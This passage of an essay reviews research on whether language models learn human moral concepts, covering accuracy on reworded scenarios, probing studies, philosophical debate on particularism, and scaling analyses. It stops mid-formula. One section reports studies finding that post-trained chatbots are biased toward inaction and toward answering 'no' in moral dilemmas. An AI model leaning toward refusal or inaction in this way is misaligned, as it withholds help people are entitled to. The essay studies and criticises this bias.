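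The results for Schröder's scenarios combine all four models, so they don't show how well GPT-5 handles them. GPT-5 seems to read the altered words, though the evidence is indirect. When Dillion and colleagues asked models to predict how confusing people would find each scenario, GPT-5's predictions correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.31 for GPT-3.5. A model that read "shave" as "shame" would have no basis for predicting confusion. To test moral judgment directly, researchers would have to calculate b for a model like GPT-5, using rewordings that are clear but differ from the originals by only a word or two. High correlations are weaker evidence, because a model can miss some changes and still get a high correlation if most of the reworded acts stay on the same side of neutral.

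### Changes that should make no difference

Someone who understands a concept should also give the same verdict when only the form of the question changes. Models have often failed this test. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral questions shifted when the labels on the options changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences could not be upheld, because the way the options were presented had influenced the answers.

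*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found a related problem, which 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates with an example. You are on an important call, and your roommate has a serious problem. The models tended to answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call to help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help.

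Suppose a model answers "yes" to the question about leaving with probability p, and to the question about staying with probability q. A consistent model has p + q = 1, and a model biased towards "no" has p + q < 1. The probability that the model favours helping, averaged over the two wordings, is (p + 1 − q)/2. If this is lower than the figure for people across many dilemmas, the model also has a stronger omission bias (a preference for doing nothing) than people do. For example, if p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, the model favours helping 20% of the time under one wording and 60% under the other, which averages to 40%.

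*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the four studies behind the finding. In one, researchers gave GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good, then compared their answers with those of 285 Americans. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did and were more altruistic. A further study with 474 participants used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas, and another adapted everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". In both, the models favored inaction and tended to answer "no", a general preference that people did not show.

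The remaining study compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained further as a chatbot showed both biases, while the pretrained model and Centaur showed neither. This suggests that the biases came from training the model to give answers people approve of, rather than from a failure to learn moral concepts from text. If so, chatbots are an unreliable guide to what pretraining teaches. But a lack of bias does not by itself show understanding, since a model that answered at random would also be unbiased.

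### Noticing which facts matter

Most scenarios in these studies are a sentence or two long and contain little besides the morally relevant details, which the writer has already picked out. In ordinary life, a person has to notice an insult in an hour of conversation before judging it. Snoswell and colleagues call the ability to notice such details moral sensitivity. About a third of the 69 papers they surveyed tested some form of it, but they found only one that gave models raw information from which to extract the relevant details.

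*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which six models and some members of the public listed the morally relevant features of a situation, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and named other information that would help. Nearly 600 assessors in each experiment then compared pairs of answers. On 12 published cases, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and four models did better at identifying the relevant features.

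The researchers then used 12 new cases that contained irrelevant details and little morally loaded language. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than the public at identifying relevant features. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as the public, and so did a group of professional philosophers.

Kilov and colleagues call this a "striking reversal", but the differences were small. They gave each source of answers a score β, with the public's set at 0. In the statistical model they used, the probability that an assessor prefers source A to source B is

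P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score for identifying features in the new cases, −0.35, which means that assessors would prefer its answer to the public's about 41% of the time. GPT-4o's score of 0.33 on the published cases corresponds to 58%. The human answers were better than average, because the researchers had picked the best of about five responses to each case. The assessors may have reacted to writing style as well as content. The experiments suggest that published cases make some models look better than they are, but not that models in general fail to identify what matters.

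Kilov and colleagues also object that predicting verdicts is not the same as reasoning well, since a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes. This is a serious objection to relying on a model for moral advice, but it has less force when the aim is to find out whether a model has learned what people think, because a model that had learned this should reproduce their mistakes.

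### The same verdict with different motives

A model can also match people's verdicts while getting the accompanying impressions wrong. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, studied judgments of a doctor who knows about fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In earlier research, two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated the doctor's character and possible motives from 1 to 6. Wu and Dreher asked five models for the same ratings, telling each to answer as people with similar demographic profiles.

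The models' average character ratings varied across the four situations much as people's did, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.95. But a high correlation is easy to reach with only four averages. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, reached 0.92 in the comparison with the smaller group, even though it rated the doctor's character almost identically for keeping quiet and for going to the newspaper (4.09 and 4.08).

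The difference was clearer for the motives. The table shows how much the average rating changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet. The human ratings used for comparison come from the smaller group.

| | Good character | Wish to help others | Wish to harm a colleague | Sense of duty | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 | +2.55 | −0.80 |
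| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 | +3.93 | −3.07 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 | +3.62 | −0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 | +4.95 | −2.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 | +1.74 | −1.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 | +0.62 | −0.31 |

People thought the whistleblower was more dutiful than someone who stayed silent, no more eager to help others, and somewhat more hostile. Every model rated the whistleblower as more eager to help, and three rated the whistleblower as less hostile. Rescaling the ratings wouldn't remove this disagreement. In four of the five models, suspected hostility was also less strongly linked to bad character than it was for people. That result is less certain because many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which can distort such comparisons.

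The models could produce these results even if they share people's concept of good character. They may capture people's dislike of spite but fail to predict that people will suspect it here. Post-training that encourages charitable answers could have the same effect, though Wu and Dreher's data can't establish the cause. Either way, a model that underestimates people's suspicions is likely to mispredict their verdict when it depends on those suspicions, for example when a whistleblower stands to inherit the boss's job. The study covers only one story. It also doesn't show how the models arrived at their motive and character ratings, because they produced the two together.

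### More than recall

The best evidence that the models learned concepts is how GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B performed on Dillion's 72 new scenarios. The models are unlikely to have read these scenarios, which changed details of harm, help, vulnerability and intention in the originals, yet their accuracy hardly fell. Recalling verdicts on the original scenarios would not explain this unless the rewording barely changed people's judgments. Most likely, the models learned general patterns in how people judge acts. For short, clear descriptions, learning these patterns is a good part of having a value concept. It also means that a short prompt can get accurate ratings from a model for many more cases than any published list contains.

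The evidence is weaker for cases where one word reverses the moral meaning, where the important fact is buried among others, or where the verdict depends on what people suspect about someone's motives. But nearly all the failures come from models that are small or that newer ones have long since surpassed. Schröder's figures are for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Centaur. Cheung and colleagues found biases in models of the GPT-4o generation, and the models that did worse than the public in Kilov's second experiment were of similar age. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the five models Wu and Dreher tested, is larger and somewhat newer, but it also overestimated how much people would see the whistleblower as wanting to help.

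More capable models probably make fewer errors from careless reading, as GPT-5's predictions of what would confuse people suggest. Greater capability may do less to reduce biases from post-training, since training can just as easily bias a more capable model toward answering "no" or toward a charitable view of a whistleblower.

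## Why can moral concepts be learned from ordinary text?

A base model can learn moral concepts without being taught ethics because the text it learns from is full of moral judgments. Judges explain their sentences, advice columnists tell readers when to apologise, legislators set higher penalties for worse offences, and novelists turn readers against a character by describing how he mistreated his brother. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) point out in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* that people also often volunteer judgments of their own and other people's actions, and that researchers have collected many of these from social media.

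A model learns such judgments by being trained to predict the next word. If it gives probability p to the word that actually comes next, its penalty is −log₂(p) bits, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. Matthieu Queloz (2025) reports in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that, after "the best type of pet is a", GPT-3.5 gave "dog" a probability of 59.49% and "horse" 0.72%. The penalty would therefore be 0.75 bits if the next word were "dog" and 7.1 bits if it were "horse". The model had picked up a common opinion about pets because that opinion helps to predict what people write. Moral opinions help in the same way. If a text reads "He read his sister's diary aloud at dinner, which was cruel", a model that gave "cruel" a probability of 1 in 8 has a penalty of 3 bits for that word, while one that gave it 1 in 1,000 has a penalty of about 10 bits.

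The share of training text that contains moral verdicts is uncertain, but even a tiny share would supply many of them. A trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) make about 50 billion sentences of 20 tokens each. If one sentence in 1,000 contained a moral verdict, the text would include 50 million verdicts.

These verdicts often conflict. A preacher, a gangster writing his memoir and a teenager complaining about her parents may judge the same act differently, and a model can predict all three judgments only if it keeps track of who is speaking. A base model therefore learns many people's moral opinions rather than one set of its own, so researchers who want a useful prediction have to specify whose judgment they mean.

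### Early evidence

Schramowski and colleagues (2022) looked for a "moral direction" in early models such as BERT and GPT-3. According to Fraser and colleagues, where phrases fell along this direction matched human ratings of their social acceptability. BERT had learned by filling in missing words and GPT-3 by predicting the next one, so the result suggested that prediction alone could teach a model to separate approved acts from disapproved ones. But phrases provide little context, and a model could do well on them just by knowing which words go with approval.

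The Allen Institute for AI taught morality more directly with Delphi, a model it released in October 2021. Its developers took an existing language model with 11 billion parameters and trained it first on common-sense questions, then on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments about everyday situations, drawn from five crowdsourced datasets. They gave Delphi only these individual cases and no general principles. Users quickly found inputs that exposed flaws in its judgment, and the developers updated it to prevent racist and sexist verdicts.

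Fraser and colleagues adapted standard morality questionnaires to test what Delphi had learned. Its answers gave the most weight to care and fairness and less to loyalty, authority and purity, a pattern typical of Americans who call themselves liberal. They endorsed every scenario that treated all people's welfare as equally important, but none in which someone caused harm for the greater good. Fraser and colleagues had expected Delphi to resemble young, English-speaking North Americans, because the people who supplied its labels were probably younger and more liberal than Americans overall.

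Delphi showed that a model can learn a particular group's moral outlook from individual verdicts. It is weaker evidence about what models can learn from ordinary text, because people produced the 1.7 million judgments specifically for research on such questions.

### What models learn before post-training

Most accuracy studies can't separate the two sources either, because they test post-trained models. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gives a practical reason for this: reliable evaluation requires a model that consistently follows instructions. A base model given a questionnaire may write more questions instead of answering.

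The choice makes the results hard to interpret. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models gave more weight to liberal moral concerns, and less to conservative ones, than a representative sample of Americans did, but it couldn't determine whether this came from pretraining or post-training. One hypothesis in the paper is that dilemmas about loyalty often set loyalty against honesty, which developers reward in post-training. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) likewise suggests that differences between five companies' models reflect their post-training methods, but the study could not test this. Post-training could also explain why models predict human moral judgments well, because people who rate a chatbot's answers may reward verdicts they share.

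Researchers can avoid asking a base model questions by using a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. If h is the list of numbers that represents a sentence at one layer of the network, the probe calculates

score = w · h + b

and classifies the sentence by whether the score is positive. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on labelled examples. Because the probe is so simple, it does well on new examples only if the model already separates the two kinds of sentence in a simple way.

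Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, applied probes to 37 snapshots from the early pretraining of OLMo-2 1B, a small model. By step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, the probes could tell sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman" with an average accuracy of 0.76, which later rose to 0.96. But a classifier that only counted words reached 0.86 on these pairs, so the test mostly measures whether the model recognises morally loaded words.

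In a harder set of 200 pairs, the action stayed the same and the context changed its moral meaning. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. In another, a man gives his last loaf of bread to either a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. There were four types of pairs, which varied the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types and tested them on the fourth, which shared almost none of the changed words with the other three.

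| Text the model had read (tokens) | Accuracy on the type left out |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| 4 billion | 0.67 |
| 11 billion | 0.78 |
| 19 billion | about 0.82 |
| 76 billion | 0.83 |
| 2.2 trillion | 0.85 |

A word-counting classifier scored only 0.60 on the same task. The model had therefore learned most of what the test measures after training on less than 1% of the text used for the last row.

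Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral meaning from context. The comparison with word counting doesn't quite establish this, because a word counter has no information that "humiliate" and "hurt" are both unpleasant words. A probe that detected only whether the changed word was pleasant would classify many of the pairs correctly. It would get the bread pair backwards, though, because "hungry" is the less pleasant word and marks the better act. Accuracy was at least 0.80 on every type, including the one that contains this pair, so pleasantness probably can't explain the whole result unless such pairs are rare.

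The study also tested whether explicit moral lessons help. Reblitz-Richardson took the snapshot from step 1,000 and trained one copy on fables and fairy tales by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen, another on repeated verdicts such as "Stealing is wrong", and a third on Darwin. On the pairs with loaded words, the probes' best accuracy ended at 0.74 for the tales and 0.75 for both the verdicts and Darwin, slightly below where it had started. The copy trained on verdicts also represented the moral distinction less robustly, in that it took less random noise to stop the probe from detecting it, but this difference was only just statistically significant after a correction for the overall strength of the model's activity. The experiment used one small model and at most half a million tokens per copy, so it can't show that moral lessons are useless, but it provides no evidence that a model needs them.

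In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven larger base models with their post-trained versions. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they used short scenarios to find a direction in each model's activity. Reddit posts that people had labelled with that concern scored higher along the direction than comparison texts did in all 35 combinations of base model and concern.

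The separation was modest. If the scores of two groups follow bell curves with equal spread, and their averages differ by d standard deviations, then a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one with probability

P = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The largest difference, for sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B, was about 0.71 standard deviations, which gives a probability of about 0.69. Guessing would give 0.5, and the weakest combinations were not far above that. Yu and colleagues had also picked the layer with the clearest separation in each case.

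Post-training affected these distinctions differently in each model, sharpening the one for care in Llama-3.1-8B and the one for sanctity in Mistral-7B but blurring all five in Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues describe this as rewiring moral structure that pretraining had already produced. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) also found distinct but related directions for moral concerns early in pretraining, and attributed their arrangement to the statistics of the text.

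Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, had reached a similar conclusion by philosophical argument. They define a concept as a set of links between signs and what the signs stand for. By this definition, a model that has learned how "fairness" relates to effort, reward and complaint has the concept of fairness, even without post-training. The conclusion follows almost directly from the definition, and only experiments can show whether the model's links match people's. Pock and colleagues also mention that such experiments are complicated by the increasing amount of training data written by language models. A recent base model may therefore have read many answers from post-trained chatbots.

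### Context that the text leaves out

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, doubt that models can learn moral concepts from text alone. Language models learn what words mean from the words that appear around them, but the researchers argue that moral meaning depends on context that speakers leave unsaid, such as social norms and intentions. For example, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" have little in common as sentences, but a standard dataset classifies both as matters of authority.

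To test this, Liu and colleagues trained BERT to sort situations by moral concern. It did far better on the training examples than on new ones. When they raised the number of training examples from 1,000 to 210,000, accuracy on the moral tasks barely improved, while accuracy on a simpler task, telling positive from negative sentiment, rose towards 100%. They also trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B to judge situations. For at least 97% of new cases, these models gave more probability to the judgments attached to similar training cases than to those of dissimilar ones. Liu and colleagues infer that the models generalise by similarity and need a close match in the training data.

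The classification results may reflect the labels as much as the models. Many people would call throwing a child out of his own birthday party a matter of care or fairness. If annotators could reasonably have chosen another label, extra data won't bring a model close to 100%. The similarity result is also compatible with understanding. Liu and colleagues measured similarity inside the model, and someone who understands betrayal would also judge a new betrayal by its likeness to earlier ones. Whether the model understands depends on whether it represents acts as similar because of their wording or because of their moral features.

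In a follow-up, *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models to spell out the missing steps: what the action is, what it would lead to, which moral concern it affects and what attitude the speaker takes to it. Generalisation improved substantially. The researchers argue that people learn to make these connections partly through physical and social experience, which models lack, so someone has to put the connections into words.

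But the researchers got the words by giving another language model the correct judgment and asking for an explanation. So a system that had itself learned from text could supply at least some of the connections that the small models lacked. That system still needed to be given the correct judgment, since DeepSeek's chat model scored only 0.47 out of 1 when asked directly to judge situations from the same dataset by answering "agree", "neutral" or "disagree".

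*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gives another reason to treat context separately. In that study, a model's agreement with people on plain scenarios was a poor guide to whether its judgments would shift as theirs did when the circumstances changed. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, agreed with people on only 35% of the plain scenarios but followed their shifts well. A model can evidently learn something about how context matters even when it disagrees with people about the plain scenarios, and an accuracy score on those scenarios would not show this.

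### The argument from patterns

Fraser and colleagues remark that if Delphi can judge situations it has never met, it must have learned some general principles. Philosophers had already made a similar argument about people. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), used it against moral particularism, the view that good moral judgment doesn't depend on principles. In outline, it runs as follows:

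1. People learn a word such as "right" or "cruel" from a finite number of cases.
2. They go on to apply it to new cases, and other competent speakers largely agree with them.
3. If the cases had nothing in common, the old ones would give no guidance about the new ones.
4. So the cases share a pattern, which people pick up when they learn the word.

The pattern is supposed to lie in facts that one can describe without moral words. Jackson, Pettit and Smith give an example of how such facts drive our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise, and think the act wrong. We then learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and change our minds. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we change them back. More generally, if D(x) is a complete non-moral description of act x and M(x) is its moral status, then

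if D(x) = D(y), then M(x) = M(y)

so two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Most particularists can accept this. It means that some function takes every full description to a verdict, but the function could be an endless list with no order in it.

Learning a moral word takes more than memorising a list of verdicts. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe every possible act. There are then 2^10 = 1,024 kinds of act, and 2^1,024 ways to divide them into right and wrong. After a learner has heard the verdicts on 500 kinds, 2^524 divisions still fit. Exactly half of those divisions classify any kind the learner hasn't heard about as right, so a learner that treats them all as equally likely can only guess. To do better, it has to favour some divisions over others, and the true one has to be among those it favours. In this sense, anyone who learns a moral word successfully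 has found a pattern.

Particularists deny that the pattern exists in non-moral terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces their view to Aristotle, who held that moral generalisations may be true only "for the most part". According to the encyclopedia's entry *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible version of the view holds that principles are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need. Fraser and colleagues note that the rule "Do not kill" needs exceptions for self-defence, for killing a spider in the house and for killing time, and it is hard to say when the list would be complete.

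In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Peter Tsu (2013) defends the claim that morality is "shapeless", meaning that the acts to which a moral word correctly applies have nothing in common that we could state in non-moral terms. He argues that the objections of Jackson, Pettit and Smith are weaker than they look, and that an argument derived from Wittgenstein gives some reason to believe the claim. An argument of this kind might hold that people learn to apply a moral word to new cases by coming to share other people's concerns and reactions. The cases plainly belong together to someone who has those concerns, but would look like a random collection to anyone else. Tsu doesn't claim to prove particularism right, and he allows that it may face other objections.

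One such objection is about moral education. Parents teach children to be kind, and a theory on which nothing carries over from one case to the next couldn't explain how. Nate Jackson (2016) thinks particularists have a serious problem if they can't explain how moral education is possible, and he draws on the philosopher John Dewey for an answer.

A middle position is that the pattern exists but is too long for anyone to state. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Marcello Guarini (2010) distinguishes standards that are short and simple enough for people to reason with consciously from standards that aren't. He imagines a principle that fills 1,000 encyclopedia volumes, which he compares to about 200 million lines of code. No person could consult it, but a computer might use it well. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, suggested that neural networks show how people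 could judge cases without principles. Guarini trained small networks to classify moral cases and used them to question this suggestion. A network that classifies new cases correctly may have learned a standard that nobody can extract from it.

### What language models add to the argument

Language models weaken the claim that learners need to share other people's concerns to learn moral concepts. GPT-5 rated dozens of newly reworded scenarios much as people did, presumably without feeling sympathy or indignation. It must have relied on the descriptions and what it had learned from earlier text. So a learner can apply a moral word to new cases without having the reactions that shaped how people use it.

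People wrote the descriptions of acts that models learn from, and they often chose words that convey a judgment as well as report what happened, such as "betray", "humiliate" and "bully". The models may have learned that acts called wrong have a great deal in common when they are described as betrayals and humiliations. A defender of shapelessness can agree, because the dispute is about whether those acts have anything in common when they are described neutrally.

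Neutral test cases, such as the new ones that Kilov and colleagues used, only partly solve this problem, because the models had still learned from loaded text. A model may recognise "told the class about his stammer" as humiliation and base its verdict on that. For a stricter test, researchers could remove evaluative words from a model's training text, add verdicts on some neutrally described acts, and check whether the model extended those verdicts to other acts. Even then, the writers' concerns would have influenced which facts they mentioned.

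A trained model that predicts people's moral verdicts on new cases shows that some pattern exists in non-moral terms, if only in a thin sense. The model is a finite program that operates on strings of characters, so one could write out, without any moral words, a rule that sorts descriptions roughly as people do. However, the rule may work by capturing how people react. A program could learn to predict which jokes audiences find funny, even if the jokes shared nothing except their effect on the audience. Similarly, "what most people would call cruel" may describe a regularity in people rather than in cruel acts. The models' success therefore supports Jackson, Pettit and Smith's claim that there is a pattern to learn, but it doesn't show that the pattern lies in the acts. It also concerns the verdicts people give, whereas Tsu's thesis is about the acts to which moral words correctly apply.

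### When values conflict

Queloz argues that models will find morality harder to learn than most subjects, because moral truths don't support one another as other truths do. He disputes a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that true things form a "relatively simple web" into which lies don't fit. If so, a model can use the web to fill gaps in its data and correct mistakes. Queloz illustrates this with the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's example of an x somewhere in a three-by-three grid. If you know that the x is in the middle row, but not in the last square of that row, you can work out that it isn't in the third column.

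Philosophers known as value pluralists hold that moral truths don't always fit together like this. Honesty matters and so does kindness, but those truths don't settle whether to tell a dying man that his son is in prison. Queloz concludes that where values conflict in this way, a model can't use the cases in its data to work out the missing ones. He presents this as a matter of degree and as a reason for people to keep doing their own practical thinking.

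The argument has less force for judgment prediction than for moral truth, because a model can predict opinions that aren't coherent. It can learn conflicting opinions, such as those of Carlsmith's Giovanni about drowning children and expensive suits, without reconciling them. Models learn irregular English verbs too. They can't infer "went" from "go", but they can learn it because it occurs so often in text.

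Rare conflicts between values are harder to learn, as rare irregular verbs would be. If people have k basic values, k(k − 1)/2 pairs could conflict. Thirty values would form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and the right balance within each may depend on how much of each value is at stake. If people weigh values by a few general rules, a model can learn those rules from common conflicts and apply them to the rest. Otherwise, it needs examples of each conflict, and Queloz's argument implies that it should be less accurate on conflicts that people seldom write about. However, a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain GPT-3.5's mistakes about disloyal coaches and killing in war, since people often write about both subjects.

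## How much information does a model's moral knowledge take up?

If a trained model judges acts roughly as people do, the information needed to do so fits in the model's file, whose size is known. A model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 gigabytes, or 64 billion bits. A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* used this figure to argue that a model's conception of goodness can't be massive, because the same 8 gigabytes also hold everything else the model knows.

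### What the file size bounds

Write v̂ for all the judgments a model would give. A program that contains the model's N parameters, the code to run them and a prompt can print any of these judgments, so

K(v̂) ≤ 8N + c

where c is the length of the code and the prompt, which is tiny by comparison. This limits the complexity of an approximation to human values. A bound on the values themselves has to include the corrections:

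K(v) ≤ K(v̂) + K(v|v̂), up to a small error

Nobody knows how long the corrections would be. Suppose v is a list of right-or-wrong verdicts on a trillion situations, and the model gets a fraction e of them wrong in no particular pattern. Identifying the mistakes then takes

H(e) = −e · log₂(e) − (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e)

bits per situation. For e = 0.05 this is 0.29 bits, or about 290 billion bits in all, more than four times the size of the model. If the mistakes follow a rule, such as "too harsh about reading in church", the corrections could be very short. For idealised values, nobody can even estimate e.

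The commenter also wondered what fraction of a model's parameters deals with goodness. The answer depends on what we count. Judging a person who cuts off an elder's beard to shame him requires knowledge of beards, elders and shame, which the model also uses to continue a story about a barber. Counting everything the judgment requires gives a figure closer to K(v), while counting only what it requires beyond this shared knowledge gives one closer to K(v|w).

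### Does accuracy grow slowly because values are detailed?

Another approach is to compare models of different sizes. If small models judge almost as well as large ones, the knowledge needed for moral judgment must fit in a small file. Takemoto made this comparison in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), using dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

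Takemoto tested 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. Each chose whom to spare in 5,000 or 10,000 scenarios, which varied nine factors such as age, sex, social status, the number of characters and whether they were crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much changing it altered the probability that the model would spare someone. This gave nine numbers m₁ to m₉ for each model, to compare with the corresponding numbers h₁ to h₉ for people:

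D = √(Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ)²)

The distance D fell as the number of parameters S rose, roughly in proportion to S^−0.10, with an R² of 0.50. At that rate, a model with ten times as many parameters has a distance about 21% smaller (10^−0.10 ≈ 0.79), and halving the distance takes about 1,000 times as many parameters (2^(1/0.10) = 2^10). The factor of 1,000 is very sensitive to the exponent, which has a standard error of 0.01. It would be about 2,200 with an exponent of 0.09 and about 550 with an exponent of 0.11.

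Size also poorly predicts an individual model's distance. After Takemoto controlled for model family, release date and reasoning ability, the exponent was 0.12, and models still typically deviated from the trend by a factor of about 1.2. A tenfold difference in size changes the distance by a factor of about 1.3, only slightly more than that deviation.

The slow gain could mean that human values contain a long tail of details, each of which rarely matters. Suppose the k-th most common detail matters in a share of cases proportional to k^−1.1, and a model with S parameters knows roughly the S most common details. Its errors then come from the details it lacks, and their total is proportional to

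Σ k^−1.1 over all k > S ≈ 10 · S^−0.1

which shrinks at the rate that Takemoto found. If this were the explanation, halving the errors would always take about 1,000 times as many details, and K(v) would be very large.

But it can't be the explanation here, because the test represents human preferences with nine numbers, which leaves no long tail for a model to miss. Storing a number between −1 and 1 to two decimal places takes less than 8 bits, so all nine take about 70 bits. Even the smallest model in the study can store millions of times that much.

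Some of the distance probably arises because the test has models choose rather than predict what people would choose, and compares each model with an average of many people. If 60% of people would spare the younger of two pedestrians, age changes the probability of being spared by 0.2 (0.6 − 0.4). A model that always spares the younger one agrees with the majority every time, but its figure is 1.0, so the test places it far from people. Post-training may also add to the distance if it discourages models from ranking lives by status or fitness.

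Results for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, also suggest that missing information isn't the main reason small models' moral judgments differ from people's. By Takemoto's fitted equation, reasoning reduces the distance from human judgments by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters but only 9% for one with 100 billion. Reasoning adds no parameters, so if it brings a small model closer to people, the model's parameters probably already contained information that it wasn't using.

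Takemoto suggests that the slow gain may reflect fundamental computational limits on acquiring human-like moral intuitions, but notes that the sizes of the commercial models are estimates, the human sample is mostly Western, and nobody has shown that a smaller distance means better judgment in practice. To look for a long tail, researchers would have to ask models to predict people's answers across thousands of kinds of conflict between values, including rare ones. If the tail exists, small models should do nearly as well as large ones on common conflicts and much worse on rare ones.

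### Small models and different kinds of "good"

Model size makes little difference to moral judgments of simple acts. For *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medicine, then made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. About 41 people rated each sentence for morality, and a similar number of others rated it for grammar. In a second set of 68 sentences, the same acts took place near an object of varying price, such as a watch or a clock.

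The table shows correlations for some of the models. People's own ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated (0.05).

| Model | Moral ratings with people's moral ratings | Grammar ratings with people's grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with people's moral ratings | Price ratings with people's moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
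| Mistral Small 24B | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.46 |

Qwen 2.5 7B ranks these acts almost exactly as people do, and it fits in about 7 gigabytes. That is a low upper limit on how much information coarse moral knowledge takes up. The test shows only coarse knowledge, because a high correlation is easy to reach with 17 acts, many of them extremely good or extremely bad.

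The same model's moral judgments affected its other ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, it rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, although the sentence has no errors. A virtuous sentence about paying for clean water got 9.29. Bad grammar and low prices, however, hardly affected the moral ratings. Cho and colleagues call the effect value entanglement. They suspect that it begins in pretraining, because people use the word "good" for deeds, sentences and objects alike, and that post-training reinforces it. It also appeared in the internal activity of base models.

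The evidence about grammar is better than the evidence about prices. Cho and colleagues compared the price ratings with retail prices and did not ask people to rate the same sentences. Some models may have treated the question as one about the whole scene, in which case a donated kidney would reasonably raise the value.

Parameter count was almost uncorrelated with the degree of entanglement (0.03 for grammar and −0.08 for price), so limited model capacity is probably not the cause. The entanglement matters for the complexity of values because people care about much besides morality. A model can rank acts by moral goodness very accurately and still mix up the kinds of good that a full record of human values would have to distinguish.

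### Counting directions

Researchers have also looked for moral knowledge inside models. A linear probe, the simple classifier described earlier, has a list of weights w that defines a direction. The similarity of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos = (w₁ · w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. OLMo-2 1B represents a piece of text at each layer with 2,048 numbers. In a space with that many dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero.

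To study how models organise moral knowledge, Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes on this model, one each for care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences to tell moral content from neutral content, which is easier than telling right from wrong. The average cosine between the six probes' directions was 0.26, an angle of about 75°. For six non-moral concepts, including tense, topic and sentiment, it was only 0.013. The model's representations of the six moral concerns therefore have something in common, but the study did not rule out that this is emotional charge rather than morality.

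If k directions have an average cosine of c̄, their main shared axis accounts for a fraction

(1 + (k − 1)c̄) / k

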